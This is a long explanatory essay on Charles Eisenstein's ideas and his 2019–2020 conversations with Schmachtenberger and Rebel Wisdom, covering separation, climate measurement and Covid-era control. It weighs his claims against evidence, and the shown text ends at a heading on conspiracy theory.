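# Charles Eisenstein's Rebel Wisdom conversations on technology, sensemaking and civilizational crisis

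## Who Eisenstein and Rebel Wisdom are, and what they mean by separation and sensemaking

Charles Eisenstein is an American essayist and speaker who argues that modern civilization rests on a mistaken idea of what a person is. In 2020 he recorded three conversations with Rebel Wisdom, a London YouTube channel and podcast. The channel's founder, the journalist David Fuller, interviewed him in two of them about the Covid-19 pandemic and about conspiracy theories. In the other, Eisenstein took questions from paying members.

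Rebel Wisdom's published descriptions of these conversations do not mention AI. People who discuss technology and AI still refer to them, mainly because of Eisenstein's general argument that technology is one branch of a very old effort to control the world. He has since applied this argument to AI. Rebel Wisdom also gave him an audience already thinking about these subjects. The channel's guests included Tristan Harris, who left a job as a design ethicist at Google because he was worried about the industry's direction, and Daniel Schmachtenberger, who studies catastrophic risks, including those from AI.

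### Eisenstein's career

Eisenstein was born in 1967 and earned a degree in mathematics and philosophy at Yale. He then spent about a decade in Taiwan as a Chinese–English translator, according to *Charles Eisenstein*, his author page at the publisher Chelsea Green. Back in the United States, he taught at Penn State, worked in construction, taught yoga and looked after his children. He also spent four years writing *The Ascent of Humanity* (2007), a history of civilization that became his first commercial success.

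In *Sacred Economics* (2011) he applied the argument to money. He argues that a currency lent at interest forces an economy to keep growing, and that growth comes largely from turning things people once did for each other into paid services. His remedies include a currency that loses value when people hoard it, a social dividend and a larger role for gifts. The book won him readers in the Occupy movement. In *Climate: A New Story* (2018) he criticizes environmentalists for valuing forests by the carbon they store. He says people should protect forests and rivers as sacred, or at least as valuable in themselves.

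He reached his largest audience during the pandemic. In March 2020 he published "The Coronation", an essay on what the crisis might change, and Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter, shared it. North Atlantic Books dropped him in 2021 over later essays in which he questioned vaccines and public health measures and compared the treatment of unvaccinated people to scapegoating. Chelsea Green published the pandemic essays as a book the next year. From May 2023 he advised Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s presidential campaign for up to $21,000 a month. In September 2026 he said he would not work for another Kennedy campaign and had perhaps been naive about the first.

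### The story of separation

Eisenstein uses "story" to mean the account of self and world that a culture takes for granted. The story he attacks begins with the modern self, which he describes in the *Introduction* to the online edition of *The Ascent of Humanity* as a discrete thing that ends at the skin (Eisenstein, 2015). He finds this self in Descartes's "I am", Adam Smith's economic man and the Darwinian organism that competes for resources. Such a self needs air, soil and other people but does not include them.

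Everything outside this self then becomes a collection of objects. Eisenstein credits Galileo, Newton, Bacon and Descartes with the full version of this picture, in which isolated observers look out on a universe of impersonal forces and masses. Nothing in that universe has purposes or cares what happens to anyone. Encheva notes in *Letter from Eliza Encheva to Charles Eisenstein* that Eisenstein, in a later book, treats the whole story of separation as the root cause of hopelessness, impotence and despair.

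In Eisenstein's account, people in an indifferent world have to manage it to be safe and comfortable, so they come to see progress as mastery. They master nature with technology and human nature with culture, in which he includes law, schooling and religion. The "ascent" of his title is this climb away from animal origins. Mastery requires measurement, so people label the world with language and number, treat it as an object through science, and turn that object into something to sell through money. Eisenstein calls all of this the "program of control". In Commune's *The Story of Separation with Charles Eisenstein (Part 2)* (2020), a podcast from June of that year, he still traces the wish to control nature to the separate self.

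Eisenstein thinks the program defeats itself because people respond to its failures with more control, which postpones the trouble and makes it worse. He compares this pattern to addiction. Antibiotic resistance is probably the easiest of his examples to follow. A drug kills most of the bacteria but leaves the ones that resist it, so doctors then need a stronger drug. Eisenstein accepts that digging sticks, fire and medicine each made life easier, and he uses the cycle of failure and added control to explain the book's central puzzle, which is how a long series of such improvements can add up to a crisis.

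Eisenstein uses the idea to explain too much. He lists the Iraq war, acid rain, ethnic cleansing, suburban sprawl and junk mail among the results of the same misconception of the self. A cause that fits all of these is very hard to test, and in the *Introduction* he names no finding that would count against it. The timing is also a problem, because if the separate self comes from Descartes and Newton, it cannot explain why people were cutting down forests in ancient Sumer.

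### Fire, tools and language

Eisenstein answers that separation is far older than the philosophers who put it into words. He takes the early date from John Zerzan, an anarchist writer who regards language, number, art and the measurement of time as a kind of original crime. In *Fire and Stone*, a section of the same book, Eisenstein (2015) accepts Zerzan's history but writes that separation was "not a crime or a blunder, but an inevitability".

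Eisenstein's account starts with stone tools, more than two million years ago. A digging stick lets a band of early humans reach new food, so the same land feeds more of them. Their numbers rise to the new limit. After that they cannot give up the stick without going hungry, and the next improvement has the same effect. Skills that each generation has to learn pile up until they form a separate human realm. Hands, eyes and posture also adapt to the use of tools. Eisenstein grants that other animals learn and pass on techniques too, and that humans differ from them in degree.

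Fire sharpened the division. A campfire separates a circle of warmth and safety from the wild outside, and its light makes the surrounding dark look darker. Fire also turns the substances of the earth into human materials, such as clay into pottery and ore into metal. It runs in one direction, from fuel to ash, and Eisenstein sees in this the model of an industrial economy that assumes endless fuel and endless room for waste. Language, counting and pictures sharpened the division in the mind by putting a system of signs between the observer and the thing observed.

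The digging stick example is the most persuasive part of this, because it doesn't depend on a theory of the self. The ratchet of food and population would have trapped even people who felt entirely at one with nature. But this weakens the larger claim, because if the ratchet is the cause, a change of belief will not free anyone from it. Eisenstein holds that technology both presupposes and reinforces separation. He may well be right, but he does not say how much of the damage comes from the belief and how much from the material trap.

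Because separation has a long history in Eisenstein's account, he cannot blame it on one invention or economic system, and he describes capitalism as more a symptom of separation than its cause. He also cannot recommend simply going back.

### Interbeing

The opposite belief is interbeing, a word that comes from the Vietnamese Zen teacher Thich Nhat Hanh. It means that each being's existence depends on others, so relationships are part of what a person is. *The Story of Interbeing*, Parallax's interview with Eisenstein, summarizes the idea as "my being is part of your being". On this view, poisoning a river injures the people who live beside it, as well as depriving them of something useful. When a member of Thich Nhat Hanh's Plum Village community asked in the interview how he had come across the term, Eisenstein replied that it had cropped up in a lot of places.

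Eisenstein gives the two beliefs most attention in *The More Beautiful World Our Hearts Know Is Possible* (2013), where *Chapter 1* covers separation, the next chapter its breakdown, and *Chapter 3* interbeing. In *The Ascent of Humanity*, he had already named the period after the collapse of the belief in separation the Age of Reunion. People in that age would keep technology but use it to take part in nature's processes instead of overriding them. Eisenstein also thinks that earlier peoples surpassed modern ones in technologies of plants, body and mind, some of which modern people dismiss as magic, but in *Fire and Stone* he gives no example that a reader could check.

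Interbeing also shapes what he thinks one person can do. He dislikes political talk about what "we" must do because no individual is that "we", and he thinks such talk ends in despair. He argues that this despair comes from separation, and that people who see themselves as connected will also see that their acts matter. Eisenstein credits small personal choices with "unsuspected transformational power" in *The More Beautiful World Our Hearts Know Is Possible*, according to the summary on his site.

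Neither conclusion follows from the fact of dependence. Ecologists would agree that people depend on forests, but a thing can depend wholly on another and still be distinct from it. In a connected system, some small changes spread but most die away, so connection alone is no reason to expect a kind act to have far-reaching effects. Eisenstein relies a good deal on intuition here, and says so. He was less cautious about timing in 2007, when he wrote that the old mode of being would end soon and that the alternative was inevitable.

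### Rebel Wisdom

Fuller had worked for Channel 4 News for a decade before he founded the channel with Alexander Beiner. In January 2018 they released a documentary on the Canadian psychologist Jordan Peterson, days before a Channel 4 interview made Peterson famous. A second film, about the affair, got more than five million views. By its own count, Rebel Wisdom released 83 films in 2019 and passed 100,000 subscribers that November. Fuller and Beiner also ran men's retreats, festivals, online courses and a members' forum.

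The early films dealt largely with Peterson and the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose group of commentators who believed that mainstream outlets were shutting out difficult subjects. From 2019 the channel turned towards people with theories of what had gone wrong with civilization. Its frequent guests included Schmachtenberger, the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, the technology entrepreneur Jordan Hall, the writer Jamie Wheal and the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist, who blames much of modern culture on a narrow, literal way of attending to the world. Eisenstein fitted in easily with this group. The last episodes came out in September 2022, and Fuller and Beiner announced a festival called "the Last Campfire" for 5 November.

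The channel's central term was "sensemaking", which means finding out, alone or with others, what is true and what matters when people do not trust their sources of information. For example, in 2021 some doctors promoted ivermectin, an anti-parasite drug, as a treatment for Covid-19, while others thought the evidence was poor, and YouTube removed some of the discussion. Viewers with no medical training had to decide whom to believe. In response, Rebel Wisdom made a film featuring an advocate of the drug, an epidemiologist who had examined the data and an emergency doctor, and published a background briefing with it.

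Fuller was a friendly host to dissenters but also scrutinized some of them, which matters when reading his interviews with Eisenstein. In May 2020 he investigated the fundraising of London Real, a rival channel that had broadcast the conspiracy theorist David Icke. In August 2021 he published a critical inquiry into the vaccine claims of Bret Weinstein and Heather Heying, two biologists he counted as friends and had often interviewed.

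The interest in sensemaking rested on the idea of a meta-crisis, in which ecological, technological, political and cultural crises share underlying causes and cannot be solved one by one. The pandemic is an example. A virus fills the hospitals, so governments close businesses. The closures strain household and public finances, which feeds distrust of governments, and people who distrust the government ignore its medical advice, which fills the hospitals again. More hospital beds would help but would leave most of this loop in place. Hall used the term "meta-crisis" in March 2020 for a crisis that was overwhelming medical, financial and cultural systems at once.

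Eisenstein wrote of a "convergence of crises" in much the same sense years earlier. He disagrees with some of the channel's other guests about the shared cause, which he thinks is a belief about the self. In the biography that Rebel Wisdom published with a March 2020 film, Schmachtenberger instead points to failures of coordination, in which separate parties cannot act together even when all of them would gain. The two diagnoses require different remedies, and the difference matters for AI because competing developers may share a fear and still not slow down.

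### The recorded conversations

Rebel Wisdom's podcast list has 214 episodes. Nine have Schmachtenberger's name in the title and two have Eisenstein's. Eisenstein's first film with the channel is not one of those two, though the notes to both refer to it.

| Conversation | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|
| *An Epidemic of Control*, interview with David Fuller | Spring 2020 | 1 hour 48 seconds |
| *The Conspiracy "Myth"*, interview with David Fuller | Film 25 May 2020, audio 9 June 2020 | 36 minutes 32 seconds |
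| *Sensemaker Q&A*, with members | 23 November 2020 | 1 hour 18 minutes 41 seconds |

Rebel Wisdom's film *An Epidemic of Control* (2020) followed "The Coronation". In it, Fuller also raised the writer Daniel Pinchbeck's criticisms of Eisenstein. The running time comes from FindCenter's entry for the film. Charles Eisenstein's *Videos* page lists the film among his talks on other channels, including those with the writer Paul Kingsnorth and the comedian Russell Brand.

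Rebel Wisdom's date for the second film's release on YouTube, 25 May 2020, is plausible but uncertain. Rebel Wisdom gave the same date for a Schmachtenberger film about the riots that followed the killing of George Floyd, which is impossible because Floyd died that day and the Schmachtenberger conversation closed a festival at the end of the month. The audio version of that conversation appeared one day after Eisenstein's, and whoever wrote the notes probably reused Eisenstein's entry and forgot to change the date.

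## Before the pandemic: the talk with Daniel Schmachtenberger on single causes and measurement

A year before the pandemic, Eisenstein talked with Schmachtenberger for two hours on Collective Insights, a podcast from the company Neurohacker. The episode, Neurohacker's *Restoring Humanity* (2019), came out on 13 March, six months after *Climate: A New Story*, and takes most of its argument from that book. The transcript is on Schmachtenberger's website as Civilization Emerging's *Restoring Humanity*. Schmachtenberger introduced Eisenstein as a friend and asked listeners to notice whether they were already classing him as an ally or a crank. In the talk, Eisenstein gave the fullest early version of the case against ordinary problem-solving that he later applied to the virus.

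### One cause and one enemy

Eisenstein distrusts any explanation that names a single cause for a large problem. He told Schmachtenberger that people find such explanations comforting because a single cause gives them an enemy to attack. In cancer research, for example, he said scientists spent decades looking for a virus they could kill or a gene they could alter. He sees the same habit in criminal justice, in the war on terror and in people's belief that money would solve all their other problems.

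Eisenstein thinks climate policy fits the habit too well. Once carbon is treated as the enemy, a government can set a carbon budget, adjust it, and rank every policy by one number. In *The Mother of All Causes*, he compares this to treating repeated strep throat with antibiotics. The drug kills the germ, but nobody asks why only some people exposed to it fall ill. He also lists possible causes of Lyme disease, including suburbs that break up forests, the loss of wolves that once ate deer, and storybooks that dress animals in human clothes. Salon (2025) reported that the environmentalist Paul Hawken has since made a similar complaint about talk of "fighting" carbon.

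Eisenstein concedes that people should sometimes attack an obvious cause directly. He has to, because the method has had some great successes. Chemists traced the thinning of the ozone layer to chlorofluorocarbons, governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the layer is recovering. Vaccination against one virus ended smallpox. A long list of causes can also be accurate but of little use. A doctor can give a Lyme patient an antibiotic but can't bring back wolves, even if their loss helped the disease spread. Attacking a single cause makes sense when removing it would remove most of the harm. Eisenstein therefore needs to show that the carbon problem is more like recurrent strep, which returns after treatment, than like ozone depletion.

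### A planet with organs

He tries to show it by treating the Earth as a living body. Even if people cut emissions to zero and put carbon-sucking machines in every city, he says, the planet would still "die of organ failure" if they went on destroying forests, wetlands and whales. In *The Organs of Gaia*, Eisenstein describes the places with the most life as the most important organs, including forests, estuaries, coral reefs and rich grasslands.

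His best example is water. In a healthy forest, leaf litter and porous soil soak up nearly all the rain. Trees draw the water up through their roots and release it as vapor long after the rainy season, which feeds more rain. Bacteria and compounds from the plants help clouds form. When people clear the forest, the bare soil can no longer absorb the rain from a storm, so the water runs off as a flood and little stays in the ground. Drought follows, which weakens the remaining trees and exposes them to fire, so more forest disappears.

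Much of this is standard hydrology. The doubtful part is the "biotic pump", a theory that two Russian physicists, Gorshkov and Makarieva, proposed in 2006. They think that vapor condensing over large forests lowers the air pressure and so pulls in moist wind from the ocean. In *The Forests and the Trees*, Eisenstein reports that, according to this theory, clearing the Amazon could cut its rainfall by as much as 90 percent, while conventional models predict 15 or 30 percent. He acknowledges that the theory is controversial and hard to prove.

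Schmachtenberger worried that water might now replace carbon as the one thing to watch. He then largely answered this himself by pointing out that Eisenstein had been describing plants, soil and insects. Eisenstein agreed and added carbon to the list, because the practices that restore the water cycle also store carbon in the ground. This is a fair reply about water, but elsewhere in the talk he named disconnection as the driver of consumption, called polarization the biggest problem facing civilization, and traced both to the story of separation. Near the end, he said that he resists his own impulse to name the key that changes everything else.

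Schmachtenberger also put the environmentalists' case for carbon. Other problems are real, they would say, but climate change is so large that it needs concentrated attention before time runs out. Eisenstein wants a different order of priorities:

1. Protect the ecosystems that are still intact, above all the Amazon and the Congo.
2. Restore damaged soil, forests, wetlands and rivers.
3. Stop pollution from pesticides, toxic waste and other sources.
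4. Cut greenhouse gases.

He expects the first three to take care of much of the fourth, since nobody who held the Earth sacred would keep developing fossil fuels. He also said he agreed on almost every practical policy with a climate activist who had publicly attacked him. He opposes fracking, offshore drilling and tar sands because they harm water and wildlife.

None of this addresses the shortage of time. Carbon dioxide builds up, and much of it stays in the air for centuries, so a delay adds warming that later cuts will not undo. If the cuts have to wait for a change of heart, they may come very late. An article in the Buddhist magazine Tricycle makes a similar case for regenerating life, but it calls fossil fuels the primary cause of warming and says that without a rapid end to burning them "there is no cure".

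Eisenstein would support a carbon tax, but he expects it to fail because an economy that must grow will keep needing energy. He compares this to a drinker who gives up alcohol while the pain behind the drinking remains. Britain has roughly halved its emissions since 1990 while its economy grew. Part of that fall came from importing goods it once made, but growth and emissions are less closely linked than the comparison with addiction suggests.

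### Life in the bubble cities

Eisenstein has another argument for people who think technology could replace all of the planet's organs. He asks them to imagine that humanity kills off the rest of nature and suffers no harm. People live in bubble cities, eat food grown in vats, regulate the air with machines and visit the lost forests in virtual reality. He then asks whether anyone would want this. A listener who recoils has a reason to protect nature that does not depend on its usefulness.

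Eisenstein (2019) treats such a future as a real possibility in *The Concrete World*, using the example of Easter Island. In the familiar account, the islanders cut down their trees and their society then collapsed into famine. Some researchers now think that rats did much of the damage and that the islanders survived in the ruined landscape, growing food in rock gardens and eating rats, until Europeans brought new diseases. Eisenstein finds this version more chilling because it suggests that people can lose most of the living world around them and carry on. He concludes that ecological damage will not force anyone to change. In August 2026 he told Nate Hagens, host of the podcast The Great Simplification, that this was the biggest change in his beliefs in ten years. The change must have come early in that period, since he already held this view in 2019.

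The thought experiment is good, partly because it works even if the claim about organ failure is false. Eisenstein weakens it by adding that it would be delusional to love something that isn't alive. This makes the value of nature depend on his belief in a living Earth, though many people love a mountain or an old house without sharing that belief.

He has more trouble accounting for people born into the bubble cities, who might not miss what they had never seen. He answers that they would feel a hunger without knowing what it was for. He told Hagens about a summer in Rhode Island without fireflies, which had no effect on his income but left him feeling "so much poorer". But he remembers fireflies, and someone who grew up without them might not feel poorer.

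### What measurement leaves out

Much of Eisenstein's objection to carbon accounting concerns what it omits. In *The Perverse Consequences of Carbon Reductionism*, he describes India's Tehri Dam, completed in 2006 after decades of opposition. The dam displaced a hundred thousand villagers. It also generated carbon credits, because it produced electricity without burning coal or gas. The simplest calculations ignored methane from the drowned plants, the carbon the flooded land had stored, and the villagers' more carbon-heavy lives in town. They also didn't count broken friendships or lost knowledge of the valley.

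A fuller account could include the methane, the stored carbon and the villagers' new consumption, and it might reverse the verdict on the dam. Eisenstein resists this remedy. He told Schmachtenberger that when dams stop salmon from swimming upstream, bears and eagles eat fewer fish and leave less nitrogen from the ocean in the forest, and the weakened forest burns more easily. He asked how anyone could put that into a metric, although he had just mentioned one. Researchers analyzing isotopes had found that half the nitrogen in some of these forests came from the sea.

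Schmachtenberger offered cholesterol as a medical parallel. A doctor sees a high number and prescribes a statin, which lowers the number but can do harm elsewhere and leaves the underlying cause untreated. He blamed the system of patents and drug approval more than any wrongdoer, since no company can recover the cost of testing a herb that anyone may sell. His point about incentives is sound, but statins are a poor example of relying on a misleading number, because they also reduced heart attacks and deaths in large trials. Researchers had tested cholesterol against outcomes that mattered more, which is usually how a bad metric can be corrected.

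The same goes for complexity in general. If a model omits salmon or soil, researchers can add them and see whether its predictions improve. A system may be too chaotic to forecast for one day next month and still have a predictable average, which is why people can plan for winter. Eisenstein is right that scientists have blind spots. According to Quanta Magazine, early meteorologists rejected the idea that forests influence weather, partly to protect their young field's credibility, and climate scientists then treated plants as passive for a long time. But researchers corrected this largely by measuring what plants do.

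Eisenstein listed the dangers of measurement most clearly in his 2026 conversation with Hagens. He said that measurement draws attention to whatever is easiest, most convenient or most profitable to measure, and away from four kinds of thing. Examples from his earlier work fit each of the four.

| What people neglect | Example | Would more measurement help? |
|---|---|---|
| Things that are hard to measure | Nitrogen that salmon carry into forests | Yes |
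| Things that would embarrass whoever pays for the measuring | Farmers evicted for biofuel plantations | Yes, if someone else pays |
| Things a culture does not think of measuring | A change in the songs of local birds | Yes, once someone notices |
| Things that have no quantity | The sacredness of the Ganges | No |

The notes to The Great Simplification's episode *The Collapse of Our Mythology* connect the list with the streetlight effect and the McNamara fallacy. The streetlight effect is named after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. The McNamara fallacy is the mistake of judging a war or a policy only by what one can count.

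When Hagens objected that people need science and numbers, Eisenstein agreed that both extend the senses and help people appreciate "the vast complex of causes and effects". This is a large concession, because it makes measurement one of the main ways of discovering the complexity he wants people to respect. He was less careful with history when he said that Galileo, Descartes, Newton and Hume all thought anything real could be measured, since Descartes believed the mind was real but took up no space.

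Eisenstein is most convincing on the last row of the table. In the climate book he imagines campaigners who try to stop a strip mine by adding up its emissions. The company offers to run its bulldozers on biofuel and plant two trees for each one it fells. The campaigners now have to argue about emissions figures, although they wanted to save the mountain because they loved it. A better model would not help them, because emissions were never really their reason for opposing the mine.

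### His doubts about climate science

Eisenstein told Schmachtenberger that he did not deny climate change but did not know for sure, and that he distrusted peer review and scientific consensus. In *Which Side Am I On?*, he calls the book's position "both skeptical and alarmist" because he doubts parts of the usual account of warming but thinks the wider ecological crisis is extremely serious.

In *A Visit to the World of Skepticism*, Eisenstein describes reading climate skeptics and their critics. They argued over the "hockey stick", Michael Mann's graph of past temperatures, which stays fairly flat for centuries and then climbs steeply. They also disagreed about satellite data and weather stations near car parks and air-conditioning vents. Each side persuaded him until he read the other. He decided that a layman could not settle the matter on the evidence and had to choose whom to trust.

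He gave up too early, because thermometers in the open ocean, far from any car park, also show warming. Glaciers are shrinking and the sea is rising. One of the hockey-stick critics he cites, the physicist Richard Muller, later set up a project to re-examine the temperature records. Muller found that the warming was real and that cities had not caused it, and in 2012 he said that humans had caused almost all of it.

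The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews this research, concluded in its 2021 assessment that human influence had unequivocally warmed the air, ocean and land. It put the human contribution at about 1.07°C by the 2010s, nearly all the observed warming. It also judged, with medium confidence, that the decade ending in 2020 was warmer than any multi-century period in the past several thousand years. Eisenstein, however, writes in a note that the Minoan, Roman and Medieval warm periods were probably warmer than the present.

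The panel does support a modest version of his argument about water. It found that large-scale deforestation probably reduces rainfall and increases runoff in the cleared areas. But warmer air also holds more moisture and drops it in heavier storms, so both deforestation and warming contribute to flooding on a cleared hillside.

Eisenstein claimed in the talk that with healthy ecosystems, changes in greenhouse gases "would not be much of a problem". Land and ocean already take up a little over half of the carbon dioxide people emit. Restored forests would take up more, but their uptake slows as they mature, while people can keep burning fossil fuels. When Schmachtenberger asked about the acidifying ocean, Eisenstein said he didn't know, then suggested that the vast oyster beds of the past had helped by locking up carbon in shells. But an oyster makes the surrounding water slightly more acidic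 as it builds its shell. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change considers it virtually certain that human emissions of carbon dioxide are the main cause of acidification at the ocean's surface.

### Transparency and "team good"

The two men also discussed control over people. Schmachtenberger asked how a society could protect itself from an isolated, disturbed man once he could get a drone swarm instead of a rifle. He rejected mass surveillance and said families and communities used to keep watch in a healthier way. Eisenstein recalled schools of the 1970s with open doors and a shooting club, and suggested that fences, cameras and metal detectors may help create the shooters they are meant to stop. But schools added much of this security because of shootings, so shootings and security would have increased together even if the security did no harm.

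Eisenstein sees one possible future in which the government watches everybody and keeps its own secrets, and another in which everyone can see everything, including what the government does. He finds hints of the open future in videos of police violence and in WikiLeaks, and he suggests that a blockchain, a shared public ledger, could reveal every payment if each account were tied to a person's biological identity. Schmachtenberger adds that information is power, so one-way surveillance concentrates power and mutual visibility spreads it.

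But equal access to information does not give people equal power to use it. An employer or a violent former husband could read the ledger too, and a government would still have the police. Eisenstein says some privacy would remain because everyone could see when someone invaded it, but this would do little to help the victim. It is also odd for a critic of measurement to want a complete numerical record of what everyone buys.

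He is more persuasive on polarization. When people's main aim is to defeat an enemy, he said, they judge new information by whether it helps their side before they ask whether it is true. His example was opponents of Donald Trump who accepted the Steele dossier, a collection of allegations about Trump and Russia, without much scrutiny. Everyone believes they are on "team good", so anything that gains the team power seems justified. He compared this to *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which Winston Smith agrees to commit murder and corrupt children to overthrow the Party, which shows that he shares its outlook.

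Eisenstein recommends judging a polarized question by looking for what both sides take for granted and what neither asks. In the immigration debate, for instance, he thinks both sides neglect the trade and military policies that drive people from their homes. He also tries to believe each view for a while and asks what would have to be true for it to be right. Schmachtenberger advises people to read a range of sources, look for partial truths and be suspicious of their own indignation.

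These are good habits for understanding an opponent, but they do not show whose evidence is better, as Eisenstein's reading on climate had demonstrated. The two men's discussion of vaccines had the same gap. Schmachtenberger sensibly wanted to consider particular vaccines, ages and doses instead of being for or against all vaccines. He pointed out that Denmark, Japan and the United States have different schedules, which shows that careful regulators can disagree about details, but not that they disagree about whether vaccines work. Eisenstein said he could lose half his audience just by publicly acknowledging that some criticisms of vaccines were valid.

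## The Rebel Wisdom conversations of 2020 on control and conspiracy

When the pandemic came, Eisenstein already had an explanation for how governments would respond. He had told Schmachtenberger that people prefer problems with a single enemy, and the new virus was a very clear one. He wrote two long essays on this in the spring of 2020, and Fuller interviewed him after each.

Rebel Wisdom published short notes on the films but apparently no transcripts. According to Rebel Wisdom, the first film covered "the deeper story of what the pandemic crisis is revealing" and Eisenstein's answers to his critics. In the second, he explained why he thinks conspiracy theory is best understood as mythology, and Fuller brought up the article "Cashing in on Covid". The notes for the November members' Q&A introduce Eisenstein but don't list any of the questions. The two essays are therefore the best guide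 to his views at the time, though he may have put things differently to Fuller.

### The reflex of control

In *The Coronation*, Eisenstein (2020) asks why governments shut down much of the world for Covid-19 but had never declared an emergency over suicide, drug overdoses or hunger, which he says kills five million children a year. He thinks nobody knows how to fight these problems because they have no outside enemy, whereas a virus comes from outside and people can resist it with quarantines, isolation and hand-washing. He suggests that institutions failing at much else welcomed a crisis they could manage, and that the public transferred its other fears to that crisis.

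Eisenstein thinks none of this required a plot. Officials share the old faith in control, so they extend control whenever they can and believe they are serving the common good. He compares them to a man with a hammer who has long been looking for a nail. He allows that "maybe this time it really is a nail" and the hammer is the right tool, but he fears that success will encourage people to use it on screws as well.

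Eisenstein's comparison with hunger is weaker than it looks. In 2013, the year he cites, about six million children under five died, and undernutrition contributed to nearly half of those deaths. Many of the undernourished children died of infections such as pneumonia, diarrhea and malaria, which vaccines, antibiotics and bed nets can often prevent or cure. Child hunger is therefore partly a problem of infection, and the methods Eisenstein calls control have already saved many undernourished children.

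The speed of the epidemic also explains much of the alarm. In March 2020 cases were doubling every few days in many countries, so a government that waited a month would face a far larger outbreak. Hunger kills at a steadier rate. That doesn't excuse neglecting hungry children, and Eisenstein insists he wants people to do more about hunger, not less about Covid.

### His estimate of the danger

In a passage updated in late April, Eisenstein guessed that Covid would kill 200,000 to 300,000 people in the United States and two million worldwide. He thought the fatality rate was probably close to 0.2 percent of those infected, because most mild cases had gone uncounted. He also said nobody knew the true figures and the final toll could be far higher.

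The guess was much too low. The United States passed 300,000 deaths in December 2020, and its total has since reached about 1.2 million. The World Health Organization estimated that 14.9 million more people than expected died worldwide in 2020 and 2021.

Evidence against the low fatality rate was available when he updated the essay. By the end of April, Covid had killed about 18,000 people in New York City, or roughly 0.2 percent of its population. For the fatality rate to be 0.2 percent, everyone in the city would have had to catch the virus, but antibody surveys that spring suggested that only about one in five had. His own example of the *Diamond Princess* cruise ship also suggested a higher rate. He reported eight deaths among 3,711 people, a fifth of whom tested positive, so about 1 percent of those infected died. The passengers were unusually old, so the rate for a whole population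 would be lower, but the ship was poor evidence that the danger had been exaggerated.

Eisenstein also predicted that people would never know what had happened. If fewer died than feared, some would credit the controls and others would say the disease had never been so dangerous. People did disagree in this way, but researchers can count deaths from every cause and compare the total with a normal year, which avoids the argument over whether someone died "with" or "from" Covid. They can also compare countries. New Zealand closed its border, eliminated its early outbreaks and had fewer deaths than usual in 2020, so strict controls did not by themselves produce a wave of deaths.

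### Safety, touch and a good death

Eisenstein's deeper complaint is that modern societies put survival above everything else. He describes a woman who sobbed in a grocery store until his friend broke the distancing rules to give her her first hug in ten days. Eisenstein's own seven-year-old son had not played with another child for two weeks. He thinks a society that sees death as the total destruction of a separate self will give up almost anything to postpone it, including play, touch and public life.

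Eisenstein asks whether a month without playmates would be justified if it saved a million lives, and then whether a year would be justified if it saved 100,000. These are good questions that governments had to face. But he dismisses them as "inhuman utilitarian thinking" and asks whether he would stop every child in the country from playing to reduce his mother's risk of dying. Few people would say yes, because he weighs millions of children against one woman and leaves out the other people's mothers who would also be protected.

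Infection also differs from the other risks he wants people to accept because it can spread to people who never agreed to the risk. A child who roams a mile from home mostly risks her own safety, but someone who hugs a stranger during an epidemic may pass the virus to others.

Eisenstein is more convincing about how people die. He writes that hospitals keep no record of whether a patient died well, and that some people would choose to die at home in company rather than take a slightly better chance of survival in intensive care. In 2020 many hospitals and care homes kept families from the dying, and official counts of lives saved don't measure that loss. But in a larger epidemic, more people would also have died among strangers in hospital.

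Eisenstein warned that pandemic measures might cause more suffering and death than they prevented, through loneliness, unemployment and fear. Later evidence is mixed. Pupils fell behind when schools closed, and poorer pupils often fell furthest behind. American overdose deaths rose by about 30 percent in 2020, although fentanyl was already driving them up. Suicides in the United States fell slightly that year. Eisenstein was right to ask for these harms to be counted, although he wrongly called the added deaths impossible to measure.

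### Monitoring and distance

The technologies Eisenstein feared were mostly ordinary. He expected governments to keep tracking phones, controlling movement and censoring information, using each new disease as a reason to bring the rules back. He also expected people to keep some distance from each other by choice, out of habit. His worst case was a society in which people shop, work, date and meet almost entirely online. By 2023, governments had lifted most of the formal controls.

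| What he feared | What happened |
|---|---|
| Phones that track contact between people | Britain closed its tracing app in 2023 |
| Official forms for leaving home | France dropped them in 2021 |
| Proof of vaccination to travel or eat out | Many countries required it in 2021, and most had stopped by 2023 |
| Work and social life on screens | Crowds came back, but Americans still do about a quarter of their paid work from home |
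| The end of concerts, handshakes and hugs | All three returned |

The general prediction was wrong, but there were abuses. Singapore told the public that its tracing data was only for fighting the virus, then admitted in January 2021 that police could use it in criminal investigations. In 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou turned bank customers' health codes red to stop them from protesting about frozen savings. The officials were using an emergency tool for a new purpose, much as Eisenstein had warned.

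Both cases suggest a remedy he barely considers: a law that limits who sees the data and sets a date for deleting it. Within weeks of the admission, Singapore passed a law restricting police use of the data to serious crimes. Such rules may fail, but they allow a society to adopt a tool temporarily.

### The virus and the "terrain"

Eisenstein also questions whether the virus was the main cause of the deaths. He reports that more than 99 percent of the Italian victims in one analysis had at least one serious chronic condition, and that three quarters had high blood pressure. He introduces "terrain theory", which treats germs more as a symptom of illness than as its cause, and illustrates it with a meme about a sick fish, in which germ theory means isolating the fish and terrain theory means cleaning the tank.

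The Italian figures mostly reflect age. Most of the dead were elderly, and high blood pressure is common among elderly Italians whether or not they catch Covid. Chronic illness raised the risk, so better general health would have saved lives. But many of these people could have lived for years with their conditions if they had not caught the virus.

The vaccines were a fairly direct test of the idea, because they trained the body against one virus and did nothing about diabetes, obesity or loneliness. In Pfizer's original trial of about 43,000 people, the vaccine prevented 95 percent of symptomatic cases. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccination prevented at least 14 million deaths worldwide in its first year. A more cautious estimate from 2025 was about 2.5 million by late 2024. Either figure is very hard to reconcile with Eisenstein's claim that vaccines "wreak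 havoc on body ecology" and so weaken immunity. The vaccines did have rare serious side effects. Their protection against infection faded, which weakened the case for some mandates, but their protection against severe illness lasted longer.

He was also too hopeful about alternative treatments. He complained that health authorities had ignored intravenous vitamin C and other supplements, though he told readers not to rush to buy any. Large trials later found that vitamin C did not help patients hospitalized with Covid.

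Proactive Progressive Populism's *Conspirituality and Charles Eisenstein* (2021), a blogger's notes on a podcast about Eisenstein, objects to his emphasis on not knowing. The blogger writes that scientists also begin without knowing, but then test and correct their guesses, and that a year of this had produced vaccines. This is a good answer because, although Eisenstein's humility was reasonable in March 2020, uncertainty about a new disease shrinks as people study it.

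### Conspiracy theory as myth

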